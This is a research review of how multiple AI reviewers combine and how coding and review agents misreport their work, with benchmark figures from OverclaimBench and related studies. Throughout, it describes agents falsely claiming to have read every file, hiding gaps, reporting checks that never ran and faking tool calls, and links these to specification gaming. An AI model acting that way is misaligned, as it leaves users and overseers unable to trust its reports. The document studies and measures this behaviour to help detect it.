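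Errors in the reference answers may explain part of the high correlation. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and all three models correctly rejected them, the models would all be marked wrong on the same 3% of items, which would be more than a third of their apparent mistakes. The same problem could make accurate models look more alike than weak ones in the other studies.

These results suggest that stronger models are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same company share more mistakes, so using models from three different developers doesn't guarantee much independence.

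### What correlation does to a vote

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a majority vote among correlated models keeps making mistakes however many models vote. Each model is correct with probability α, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine their answers. As the number of models grows, the vote's error rate approaches

Φ[Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ÷ √ρ]

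where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With models that are right 70% of the time, the error rate falls from 30% to about 5% if ρ is 0.1, but only to about 20% if ρ is 0.4. With independent models it would approach zero.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which one. Document review has an advantage because a person can check a finding against the text even if only one model reported it.

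### Recall and false alarms together

Judging whether a way of combining models improves a review requires measuring false alarms as well as recall. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) measured both on 202 samples of Python code, 100 with a security flaw and 102 with the flaw fixed. Four agents examined each sample for security, correctness, performance and style. The agents weren't four different models, and Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the analysis.

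| Way of combining the agents | Flawed code flagged | Fixed code flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling: a warning from the security or correctness agent is enough | 82.7% | 85.0% | −0.09 |
| Weighted vote of the agents | 37.7% | 35.3% | 0.06 |

Neither rule reliably distinguished flawed code from fixed code. Replacing the vote with pooling changed the threshold for reporting, but sensitivity (d') stayed at about zero. Rajan presents the high recall as justifying the false alarms, but a program that flagged every sample would have 100% recall and slightly higher precision (49.5% against 48.8%). The test was hard because the flawed and fixed versions sometimes differed by a single check.

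Voting can help when the individual models are already fairly good. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a majority vote of three models had higher recall and fewer false alarms than single models. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer about one item, which is much easier to put to a vote than an open-ended list of defects.

The best voting threshold depends on which mistakes the models tend to make, and it isn't always a simple majority. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models judge whether other models' output was valid. They tended to approve too readily, so an objection carried more information than an approval. Rejecting an output when as few as four of the 14 objected gave a maximum error of 2.8%, compared with 4.8% for a simple majority. On code, *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that requiring more agreement helped models confirm that a flaw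 had been fixed but made them slightly less accurate at detecting flaws.

Agreement is still useful for deciding what to read first. In *Beyond Agreement* (2026), eight models marked biomedical terms in text. Terms marked by only one model were correct 26.6% of the time, and terms marked by all eight were correct 94.0% of the time. A review tool could rank findings by how many models reported them. A strict vote would discard every finding reported by only one model, including the quarter or so that were correct.

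#### Letting the models debate

Models can also discuss their findings before deciding. *SWR-Bench* includes CR-Agent, a tool in which two agents debate a code review. Averaged over three models, CR-Agent had 18.1% recall and 6.2% precision, while a simple prompt had 20.4% and 9.2%. The two methods also used different prompts, so the debate may not be the only cause of the difference.

*VeRA* (2026) reports a much better result on 195 proposed answers to mathematics problems, of which 137 were wrong. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted 18% of the wrong answers, and a debate accepted 2%. The debate also rejected fewer of the correct answers, 36% compared with 48%. But it used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the exchange between models was necessary. A vote among 25 separate judgments might have done as well.

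*MedGuards* (2026) compares debate with voting for detecting errors in medical text. Debate raised the detection score from 0.693 to 0.713 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.653 to 0.695 for GPT-4o-mini. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents did only slightly better than a vote on their first answers, and it consistently made them more likely to all agree on a wrong answer. A developer who wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore record each model's findings before the debate begins.

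### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Two reviewers can also provide an estimate of how many defects a document contains, without the planted errors that the seeding method needs. If they find n₁ and n₂ defects, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ ÷ m

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this estimate for proofreaders in 1975, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) explains the reasoning. If two reviewers find shares p and q of all N errors, their counts are n₁ ≈ pN and n₂ ≈ qN. If they also work independently, they have about pqN errors in common, so multiplying their counts and dividing by the number in common gives about N.

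Klazar also proves that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, but the guarantee is very cautious. If two reviewers each find 70% of the errors, there must be about 11,500 errors before the proof guarantees a 95% chance that the estimate is within 20% of the true total.

Correlation between reviewers is a bigger problem. Suppose a set of contracts has 100 defects and two reviewers each find 70. If their findings are independent, they have 49 in common, and the estimated total is 70 × 70 ÷ 49 = 100.

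Now suppose 50 defects are so easy that both reviewers always find them, and each reviewer has an independent 40% chance of finding each of the other 50. Each still finds 70 on average, but they now have 50 + 8 = 58 in common, so the estimate falls to 70 × 70 ÷ 58, or about 84. Together they have found 82 defects and missed 18, but the estimate implies that only two or three remain. If both reviewers found exactly the same 70, the estimate would be 70, implying that none remained.

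Real reviewers show the same bias. In Song's test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found 56 and 64 of the 150 planted errors, with 35 in common, so together they found 85. The formula estimates a total of 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102 errors, which would mean the two models missed about 17, but they actually missed 65.

False alarms in the lists can also make the estimate too high. If each of the two independent reviewers in the first example also reported 20 defects that didn't exist, with no overlap, the estimate would be 90 × 90 ÷ 49, or about 165. As with error seeding, people have to confirm the findings before calculating the estimate. Even then, correlation between reviewers usually makes it too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

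## Reports that everything was read

Pooling several reviewers' findings, or using the overlap between them to estimate what the reviewers missed, makes sense only if each reviewer read the document. An agent working through a folder of files may not have read them all, and the user usually has only the agent's own report as evidence.

### Three ways to describe an incomplete review

Suppose an agent reviews the software licence and its 20 schedules, each in a separate file, but opens only 12 of the schedules. The statement "I read all 20 schedules in full" would be an overclaim, because the agent's transcript shows that it didn't. "I reviewed the licence and its schedules for conflicts" would leave an undisclosed gap, because it neither claims that the agent read everything nor mentions the eight unopened files. "I read 12 schedules and searched the rest for the word 'liability'" would be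 an admission.

Smyth and colleagues use the same three categories but call an undisclosed gap an "omission". In their test, a report is an overclaim only if the agent explicitly says it read files in full, at least one of those files never reached its context, and nothing else in the report qualifies the claim. They count overclaims and undisclosed gaps together as misleading.

An overclaim differs from a wrong finding, such as the conclusion that the cap covers data breaches. It also differs from a hallucinated fact, such as a nonexistent court decision, which someone has to look outside the transcript to detect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes another problem, in which the model confidently gave answers it was unsure of, and a list of opened files wouldn't reveal such cases.

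An overclaim also doesn't have to be deliberate. Calling it a lie would require showing that the model meant to mislead, and Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition. Anthropic says its Mythos 5.1 model is more willing than other recent Claude models to state known falsehoods when a system prompt tells it to, if it expects little harm. But the agents in the overclaiming test had no instruction to lie or conceal anything.

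### Hard cases

An agent can see a line of every file without reading the files. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs in a folder, and its transcript shows text from all 240 but only 57% of the lines. Under Smyth and colleagues' lenient rule for touched files, this isn't an overclaim. A user who took "read" literally would still have the wrong idea of the work. (Sol did find all three planted defects.)

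Targeted searches can be a sensible way to review a large folder, provided the agent describes them accurately. In a review of 221 code files, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read about 100 in full and searched the others for certain kinds of error. That counts as an admission that it hadn't read everything, even though 54 files never reached its context. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed the same folder and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and Terra didn't disclose that it had seen nothing from 85 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also left a gap undisclosed when it wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21.

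A main agent can also pass on a false claim from a subagent. If a subagent opens half of the schedules and returns "all schedules reviewed", the main agent may repeat the claim with nothing in its own context to show that it is false. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim by the evidence in the agent's own context, but they measure it from the pooled records of the main agent and its subagents, so they would count this case. Counting it seems right for a user, who deals with the system as a whole. A developer needs to know where the false claim started, because the main agent can't correct it unless it receives a list of the files the subagent opened. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

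Sometimes the tool output in the record is misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive with 4,772 documents from 1920. Its search tool returned at most 20 documents and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported that it had searched the "FULL text" of a document when it had searched at most the first million characters. An agent that repeats either statement is wrong about how much it covered, but nothing in its transcript contradicts the statement, so this isn't an overclaim either.

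Jeffries tested how much the wording matters by giving three 2026 models the same search results, described in two ways. With the original wording, 62% of answers about capped lists contained a false claim of completeness. When the tool's output gave the full total and warned that the list was incomplete, none did. For searches that stopped before the end of a document, the improved wording reduced the share from 100% to 8%. For some tools, the improved wording also included instructions to the model, so the extra facts may not account for all of the improvement. Still, developers can prevent many such false claims by correcting the tool's output, without changing the model.

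### The OverclaimBench experiment

OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, has five scenarios. In each one, an agent reviews a folder and writes a one-page brief, and is instructed to state how it scoped its review.

| Scenario | Files to review | Tokens in the folder | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure configuration | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
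| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Sign-off on a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

The largest folder takes up 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, and the other folders take up 27% or less, so agents using these models had room to read everything. The token counts behind these percentages include a few extra files, such as indexes and meeting notes, that don't count towards coverage.

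The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did every scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios because of its security safeguards. That left 1,140 runs.

A program used the tool calls to determine which files had reached each agent's context. When a run had left a file untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 received the agent's report and lists of the touched and untouched files, but not the transcript, and sorted the report's wording into one of the three categories. It judged each of these reports eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an undisclosed gap, which doesn't affect the combined count of misleading reports. This consistency doesn't prove the judgments were correct,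 but the category is clear from the wording in most of the published examples.

| Model | Touched every file | Admission | Undisclosed gap | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
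| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| All | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those runs, 622 (80.4%) ended in a misleading report. That share ranged from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

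Grok-4.6 made just eight overclaims, but it left 54 gaps undisclosed, and its misleading share is close to the average. Counting only overclaims would make it look like the most honest model. Opus 5 always included a statement about its coverage, but that statement was false in 36 of 61 incomplete runs.

Some agents claimed to have read far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In the security audit, which had the smallest folder, Claude Fable 5 touched 41 of 100 files, claimed to have read the full source and reported none of the four planted defects. Agents that had read less than a tenth of a folder claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

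### How far these rates apply

Leaving a file unopened isn't always a fault. An engineer with an hour to assess a payments service would also skip the files that only list constants. The 67.9% is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of the reviews than the 80.4% is about the reports, since the prompt included a question about scope that an agent could have answered truthfully in one sentence. But the categories don't reflect the size of the gap, so a report counts the same whether it hides one unopened file or 495.

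Smyth and colleagues also warn against applying the rates to other kinds of work. They built large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it or its developer. The agents may have recognised that they were being tested. If they are less careful when they think nobody is watching, the real rates are higher. There were also only five scenarios, which is very few even though each model ran them repeatedly.

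For short tasks the rate can be close to zero. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents that handle requests from bank customers. In 0.1% of 3,120 episodes, an agent explicitly claimed to have completed something without a matching action in the record. The agents more often made the opposite mistake and denied an action they had carried out. The low rate of false claims is compatible with the result for the 240 proofs, because reading them takes many steps and a bank transfer takes one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found overstated completeness in everyday coding work, where it was the largest group of exaggerated success claims (110 of 235).

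### What a claim of completeness is worth

If an agent reports that it read every file, how likely is that to be true? In OverclaimBench, 409 runs made the claim falsely and 366 touched every file. If all 366 also made the claim, the share of true claims would be

366 ÷ (366 + 409) = 47%

The judge didn't examine the reports of runs that had touched every file. Some of those reports may not have claimed completeness, so 47% is a maximum. The maximum is about a third for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, and zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is 69% for Grok-4.6 because that model rarely claimed a complete review.

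If "read" means reading every line, the share of true claims is even lower. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs, or about 220. Even if all of these runs claimed completeness, and no other run that had touched every file did, the share would be 220 ÷ (220 + 409), or 35%.

A user learns even less from a report that simply doesn't mention a gap. Of all runs, 32% touched every file. Excluding the 152 runs whose reports admitted a gap, 366 of the remaining 988, or 37%, touched every file. So the lack of an admission raised the chance by only about five points. All these percentages depend on the tasks. With a folder of three short files, nearly every claim of completeness would probably be true.

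Agents' admissions of incomplete work seem to be more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the record of what they had built and run. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate could still be above 10%, and the banking agents' false denials show that an agent's account can be wrong even when it claims little. But a reader can usually act on an admission without much risk. If Opus 5 writes that it skipped 113 proofs, as it did in one run, the reader knows which ones to check.

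### Adding subagents

If agents stop early because there is too much to read, sharing the reading among subagents should help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. One prompt told the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and the other told it to do everything itself. Each model did 100 runs with each prompt, 1,200 in all, and every agent followed its instruction.

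| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file untouched, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Admissions among those runs | 66 | 12 |

Subagents improved the reviews. They also reduced the total number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because fewer runs left a file untouched. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to disclose it.

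The increase came mostly from the Claude models. Their misleading share of incomplete runs rose from 65% without subagents to 88% with them, while the GPT-5.6 models' share rose from 95% to 98%. With subagents, the Claude models admitted gaps far less often, in 10 of 85 incomplete runs compared with 56 of 159, and left 18 gaps undisclosed, up from none. They overclaimed at about the same rate, in 65% of incomplete runs without subagents and 67% with them.

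A main agent that didn't do the reading may not know which files its subagents skipped. That would explain why reports with subagents admitted skipped files less often and more often said nothing about them, rather than making more false claims that everything was read, although Smyth and colleagues didn't test this. The incomplete runs with subagents may also have differed in kind from those without. If subagents mainly completed the reviews that would have been reported more carefully, the misleading share of the remaining incomplete runs would rise even if no agent became less candid. The result for Opus 5 is especially uncertain because only six of its runs with subagents were incomplete.

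Subagents raised recall here because a single agent had left so much unread, and the main agent could still open files and compare them. A strict partition, where each worker sees only part of a document, removes that ability and lowers recall, so the two results are consistent.

### What overclaims hide

Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. (Smyth and colleagues describe the 1.8 in their discussion as the added risk of missing at least one defect, but it is a ratio of the rates for individual defects.) Differences in how much the agents read could explain the gap by themselves, so it doesn't show that agents that falsely claim completeness also think less carefully.

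Across all runs, agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the others. If r is the share of defects whose evidence an agent has read, then

share reported = 0.832 × r + 0.018 × (1 − r)

The last column of the table gives the value of r that would produce each miss rate.

| Type of run | Defects missed | Miss rate | Evidence read, if reading explains everything |
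|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% | 81% |
| Undisclosed gap | 273 of 650 | 42.0% | 69% |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% | 49% |
| Admission | 367 of 478 | 76.8% | 26% |

So if agents that overclaimed had read the evidence for about half of the defects, and agents that touched every file had read it for about four fifths, the difference in reading alone would explain the two miss rates. Both fractions are plausible, since an agent can touch every file without reading every line. The calculation assumes that all defects are equally easy to report after reading, but the defects in the proofs were harder to detect than the others. The proof review also had a higher share of admissions, so its harder defects probably account for part of the 76.8%.

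The miss rate for runs with admissions also shows that an honest report can come from a poor review. An overclaim is harmful because it leaves the user with no reason to look further. Agents missed planted defects 1,702 times in all, including 993 times in runs with misleading reports. These counts come from repeated runs on just 15 defects, so the rates could be quite different with another set.

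Agents failed to report about one in six defects whose evidence they had read. To investigate this, Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one defective proof to sign off. When the model approved it, it had restated the faulty step correctly, with the condition that the standard argument would use. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without one. They suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. In such a case, a model can truthfully report that it read the file but not that it checked every line, and a record of opened files can't show the difference.

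### Explanations from training

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could lead agents to overclaim.

The grader may be unable to tell finished work from work that only looks finished. If it sees only the final report, it could score "I skipped 59 files" lower than "I read everything", and training would then discourage such admissions. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent satisfies the measure of success without achieving the intended goal. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, blaming graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite work in which training on human ratings made models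 more convincing but not correspondingly more correct.

Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long projects. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and blames it mainly on poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. The models tended to skip the tricky parts of a task, where failure would have been visible, and then return a long list of what they had done. When he asked directly whether they had completed the instructions, they typically said at once that they hadn't. So the information was available to the models when they wrote their reports, and asking directly may be an easy way to get it.

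Greenblatt set up a check that let an agent stop only after it stated that it had thoroughly completed the task. The agent sometimes stated this when it was clearly false, though Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way. His account is one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and he says ordinary users would see the problem less often.

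The other explanation is that the training tasks were too short, which could lead to false reports even if the graders were accurate. If agents always did the work they reported during training, the goal of finishing and the goal of reporting completion would have earned the same rewards. An agent that had learned only to report completion would behave perfectly until it met a task long enough for the two goals to lead to different behaviour. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The banking agents' low rate of false claims fits this explanation, since their actions took so little work, but it fits the first one equally well. Both explanations also fit a finding that Smyth and colleagues cite from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks. Training records could help to decide between them, since they should contain false reports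 that earned high scores if graders were at fault, but hardly any false reports if the tasks were too short.

Greenblatt also noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context, which suggests a habit of stopping before the limit. That habit can't explain much of the OverclaimBench results, because four of the five folders used at most 27% of any proprietary model's context window. Agents trained on short tasks may also learn to stop early even when they have room to continue, and Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened.

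Training often gives an attempt a single score, so a good score reinforces any false statement in the agent's report along with everything else it did. A grader that reads the whole transcript could penalise the false statement, if the transcript is accurate. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, some agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

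OpenAI has tried to fix this problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, and it reported that this reduced o3's false claims. But in OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped before finishing a task it could have completed.

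## Reports that a check passed, and how to test them

An agent can read every file in a folder and still misreport the checks it made. Suppose an agent reviews the software licence and writes "Cross-reference check passed". The client will probably assume that the agent ran the check, that it found no broken references, that the check covered the current draft, and that the licence's references are therefore sound. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. For example, if the agent edited section 7 after running the check, the check did pass, but on an older draft.

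The client may also infer too much from a true report. Every reference can point to the right section even if the cap in section 3 conflicts with the exception in section 7.

### Four claims in the word "passed"

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* collects conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's account of its work and the agent then admitted the problem. The researchers compared 339 of the agents' claims with the session records and sorted them by what was wrong. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or don't support it, so an unfaithful claim isn't always false.

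The simplest error is to report something that never happened. In one session, an agent reported adding an explanatory tooltip in seven places in an app. In one of those places, it had imported the tooltip code but never attached it to the chart button it was meant for. The same can happen with a check. Anthropic published a three-day conversation in which Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to watch a set of automated tests until they passed. The model kept writing that it was watching, although the subagent it had assigned to do so had silently stopped. The user repeatedly noticed failing tests before the model did.

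An agent can also run a check and misreport the result. One agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting problems, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". These showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". But Biome can print that output even when it has found errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

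Sometimes a check does pass, but on the wrong version. An agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its output named an older version of the code. That version was still running, and the new one hadn't started.

Finally, a real result on the right version may not support the conclusion. A developer's plugin made a program hang on startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it alone with a simulated client, where it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the developer that the program would start normally. But the test had not involved the real program, which still hung when the developer tried it.

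| What the report got wrong | Claims, of 339 |
|---|---|
| Whether or when an action happened, or what it changed | 13 |
| The result of a check or lookup | 21 |
| Which version or state of the work a result belonged to | 12 |
| Whether an edit or a limited check proved that something works | 56 |

The last row belongs to a larger category, overstated success, which accounts for 235 of the 339 claims (69.3%). In most of the others in that category, the agent said unfinished work was complete, or said the code would work under conditions it didn't handle. Many of these reports also described real edits and passing tests. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong repository. Confirming that the tests ran would not have exposed this error.

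These proportions cover only claims that a user noticed and challenged. Users easily notice when a program hangs, but a client may never find out that a contract check ran on an old draft. Errors about results and versions could therefore be more common than the table shows.

### How common such reports are

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those had more than one. The sampling margin of error is about ±4.5 percentage points. The true share may be higher, because the researchers left claims unresolved when the records had too little evidence to judge them.

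Some of these claims don't matter much, such as a wrong count in one report that didn't affect its comparison of two directories. The sessions also come from public software projects whose developers agreed to the logging, so the rate could differ in private companies or for document reviews.

In the cases that users challenged, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These figures leave out the time users spent testing the work or deciding what to write. They also include work that the task required anyway, such as finishing a part the agent had skipped, so they don't isolate the messages and time that the false report added. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other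 sessions, although the broken software may have annoyed them more than the false report.

Scientific work has a similar problem. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial research agent. Three other model sessions judged each of the 1,602 runs, with access to the final answer, a digest of the agent's actions and any files it had produced. They could mark 16 kinds of failure. The most common was overclaiming, which they marked in 31.4% of assessments.

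The judges often disagreed about which runs overclaimed. At least one judge marked 54.4% of the runs, at least two marked 26.9%, and all three marked only 12.9%. These figures give a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed much better on how the nine models ranked in overall quality. No human scored any of the runs, so we can't tell whether the strict or the lenient judges were right about overclaiming.

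The overclaiming mark seems to cover exaggerated scientific conclusions as well as false reports of work. Of the assessments in which a judge found statistical malpractice, 92% also had the overclaiming mark. The 31.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents invent checks.

Overclaiming rates for individual models ranged from 6.4% of assessments for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Sol was also one of the three judges and scored its own runs generously, but even if it never marked itself for overclaiming, the other two judges would have marked it only 9.6% of the time on average. In OverclaimBench, however, 95% of Sol's incomplete reviews ended in a misleading report, so a low rate on one kind of work, under one definition, is a poor guide to the rate on another.

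Developers also report on new models' behaviour in system cards, the safety reports published with a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is encouraging about Astra's conduct in general, but the figure isn't specific to false claims of completion. Such claims could be just as common in both models, especially if a wrong "all clean" doesn't count as severe. OpenAI also cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

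### When the agent's own check really passes

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how likely an agent's work is to be correct when the agent truthfully reports that its check passed. They studied ten agents that solve programming and system tasks by typing commands. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times. Three judge models identified when the agent first had a complete solution and what its next checks showed. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test, which the agent never saw.

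| Measure | Average over the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| Checks exposed the error in an incorrect solution | 61.4% |
| Solution really was incorrect when checks exposed an error | 92.7% |
| Solution was correct when checks found no error | 51.5% |
| Agent repaired an error that its checks had exposed | 49.4% |

The agents almost always checked their work, and they were usually right when they found an error. But a clean result was little better than a coin toss. This is largely because most first solutions were wrong. If p is the share of solutions that are correct before the check, then

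chance of being correct after a pass = 0.90 × p ÷ [0.90 × p + 0.39 × (1 − p)]

The checks passed 90% of correct solutions and 39% of incorrect ones. The published averages fit about 31% of first solutions being correct, so a pass raised the chance that a solution was correct from 31% to about 51%. If 90% of first solutions had been correct, the same checks would have raised it to about 95%. A solution that passes is therefore least likely to be correct on difficult tasks, where users most need the check.

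The 51.5% applies to the first complete solution, not the final report. The agents kept working, and by the end the share of correct solutions had risen by an average of 25 percentage points. The figures also depend on the judge models, which produced fully correct annotations for 77% to 87% of a small set of human-reviewed runs. All ten agents ran in the same software, which may have encouraged them to check their work.

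An agent that has misunderstood a task may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and its work will then pass. A reviewer that reads a liability cap as covering data breaches could check that conclusion against section 3 repeatedly and never find the exception in section 7. An outside test is more likely to expose such an error. Luo and colleagues had an official test for every task in these experiments, but most contract reviews don't have one.

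### Comparing a report with the record

A user who can't test the work directly can at least compare the report with what the agent did. FaithDetector, a tool developed in the study of work reports, automates this. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the session record. It looks for the kinds of error that the researchers found in the 339 claims and gives an excerpt and a reason for every verdict.

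The researchers compared it with the same model given a plain request to find unfaithful claims in the report. The plain version could also read and search the session record. The test used 2,356 claims from the random sample, about 484 of them unfaithful. The counts in the table are approximate because they come from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | about 421 (87%) | about 289 (60%) |
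| Unfaithful claims missed | about 63 | about 195 |
| False alarms | about 42 | about 78 |
| Precision | 91% | 79% |

Both versions had access to the record, so access alone can't explain the difference. Going through the claims one by one, with a list of typical errors, probably helped FaithDetector. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the discrepancy, and the plain version didn't.

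The test may somewhat overstate FaithDetector's accuracy. The answer key omits any claim that nobody extracted from a report, so the detector isn't penalized for missing it, and the researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. Precision would also be lower if unfaithful claims were rarer than the roughly one in five in this test. At one in fifty, precision would be only about 44%.

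Comparing claims with the finished product is harder than it may seem. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined ten announcements of completed code fixes in a live system with 19 agents. They searched the file named in each announcement for the code the fix should have added. They found it in six cases and concluded that the other four failed verification.

But Lei and Lei found the expected code for those four fixes too, which accounts for all ten. In two cases, it was in a different file. In the third, it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder the search didn't cover. In the fourth, it was in the named file, and Lei and Lei can't reproduce their own verdict that it was missing. They didn't run the code, so they can't tell whether the fixes worked.

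They also tested whether each file had changed at or after the announcement, and seven of the ten had. An honest agent can fail this test if it repairs a file before announcing the repair, because the file's timestamp will be earlier than the announcement.

Ten cases from one system can't establish a general failure rate. The 95% interval for six out of ten runs from 26% to 88%, and changing one verdict would move the result by ten percentage points. One author also operates the account that made the announcements, so it isn't clear how many of them a model wrote. The audit illustrates why a checker, too, should record exactly what it searched for and where.

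Even a complete comparison with the record can fail if the record is misleading. The archive search tool that Jeffries studied reported 20 documents when thousands matched, which misled the models that wrote answers. To test whether such output would also mislead models that checked answers, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about totals, search limits and page numbers, and had three verifier models judge whether the tool's output supported each one. The verifiers accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments, but rejected them in all 90 when the output included the missing limits and totals.

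The original wording asked verifiers whether the answer followed from the output, and it seemed to, so accepting the answers was a reasonable mistake. Jeffries therefore tried changing the question, supplying the missing facts, or doing both. Two verifiers checked each of 46 false answers that agents had written themselves. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted them.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
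|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

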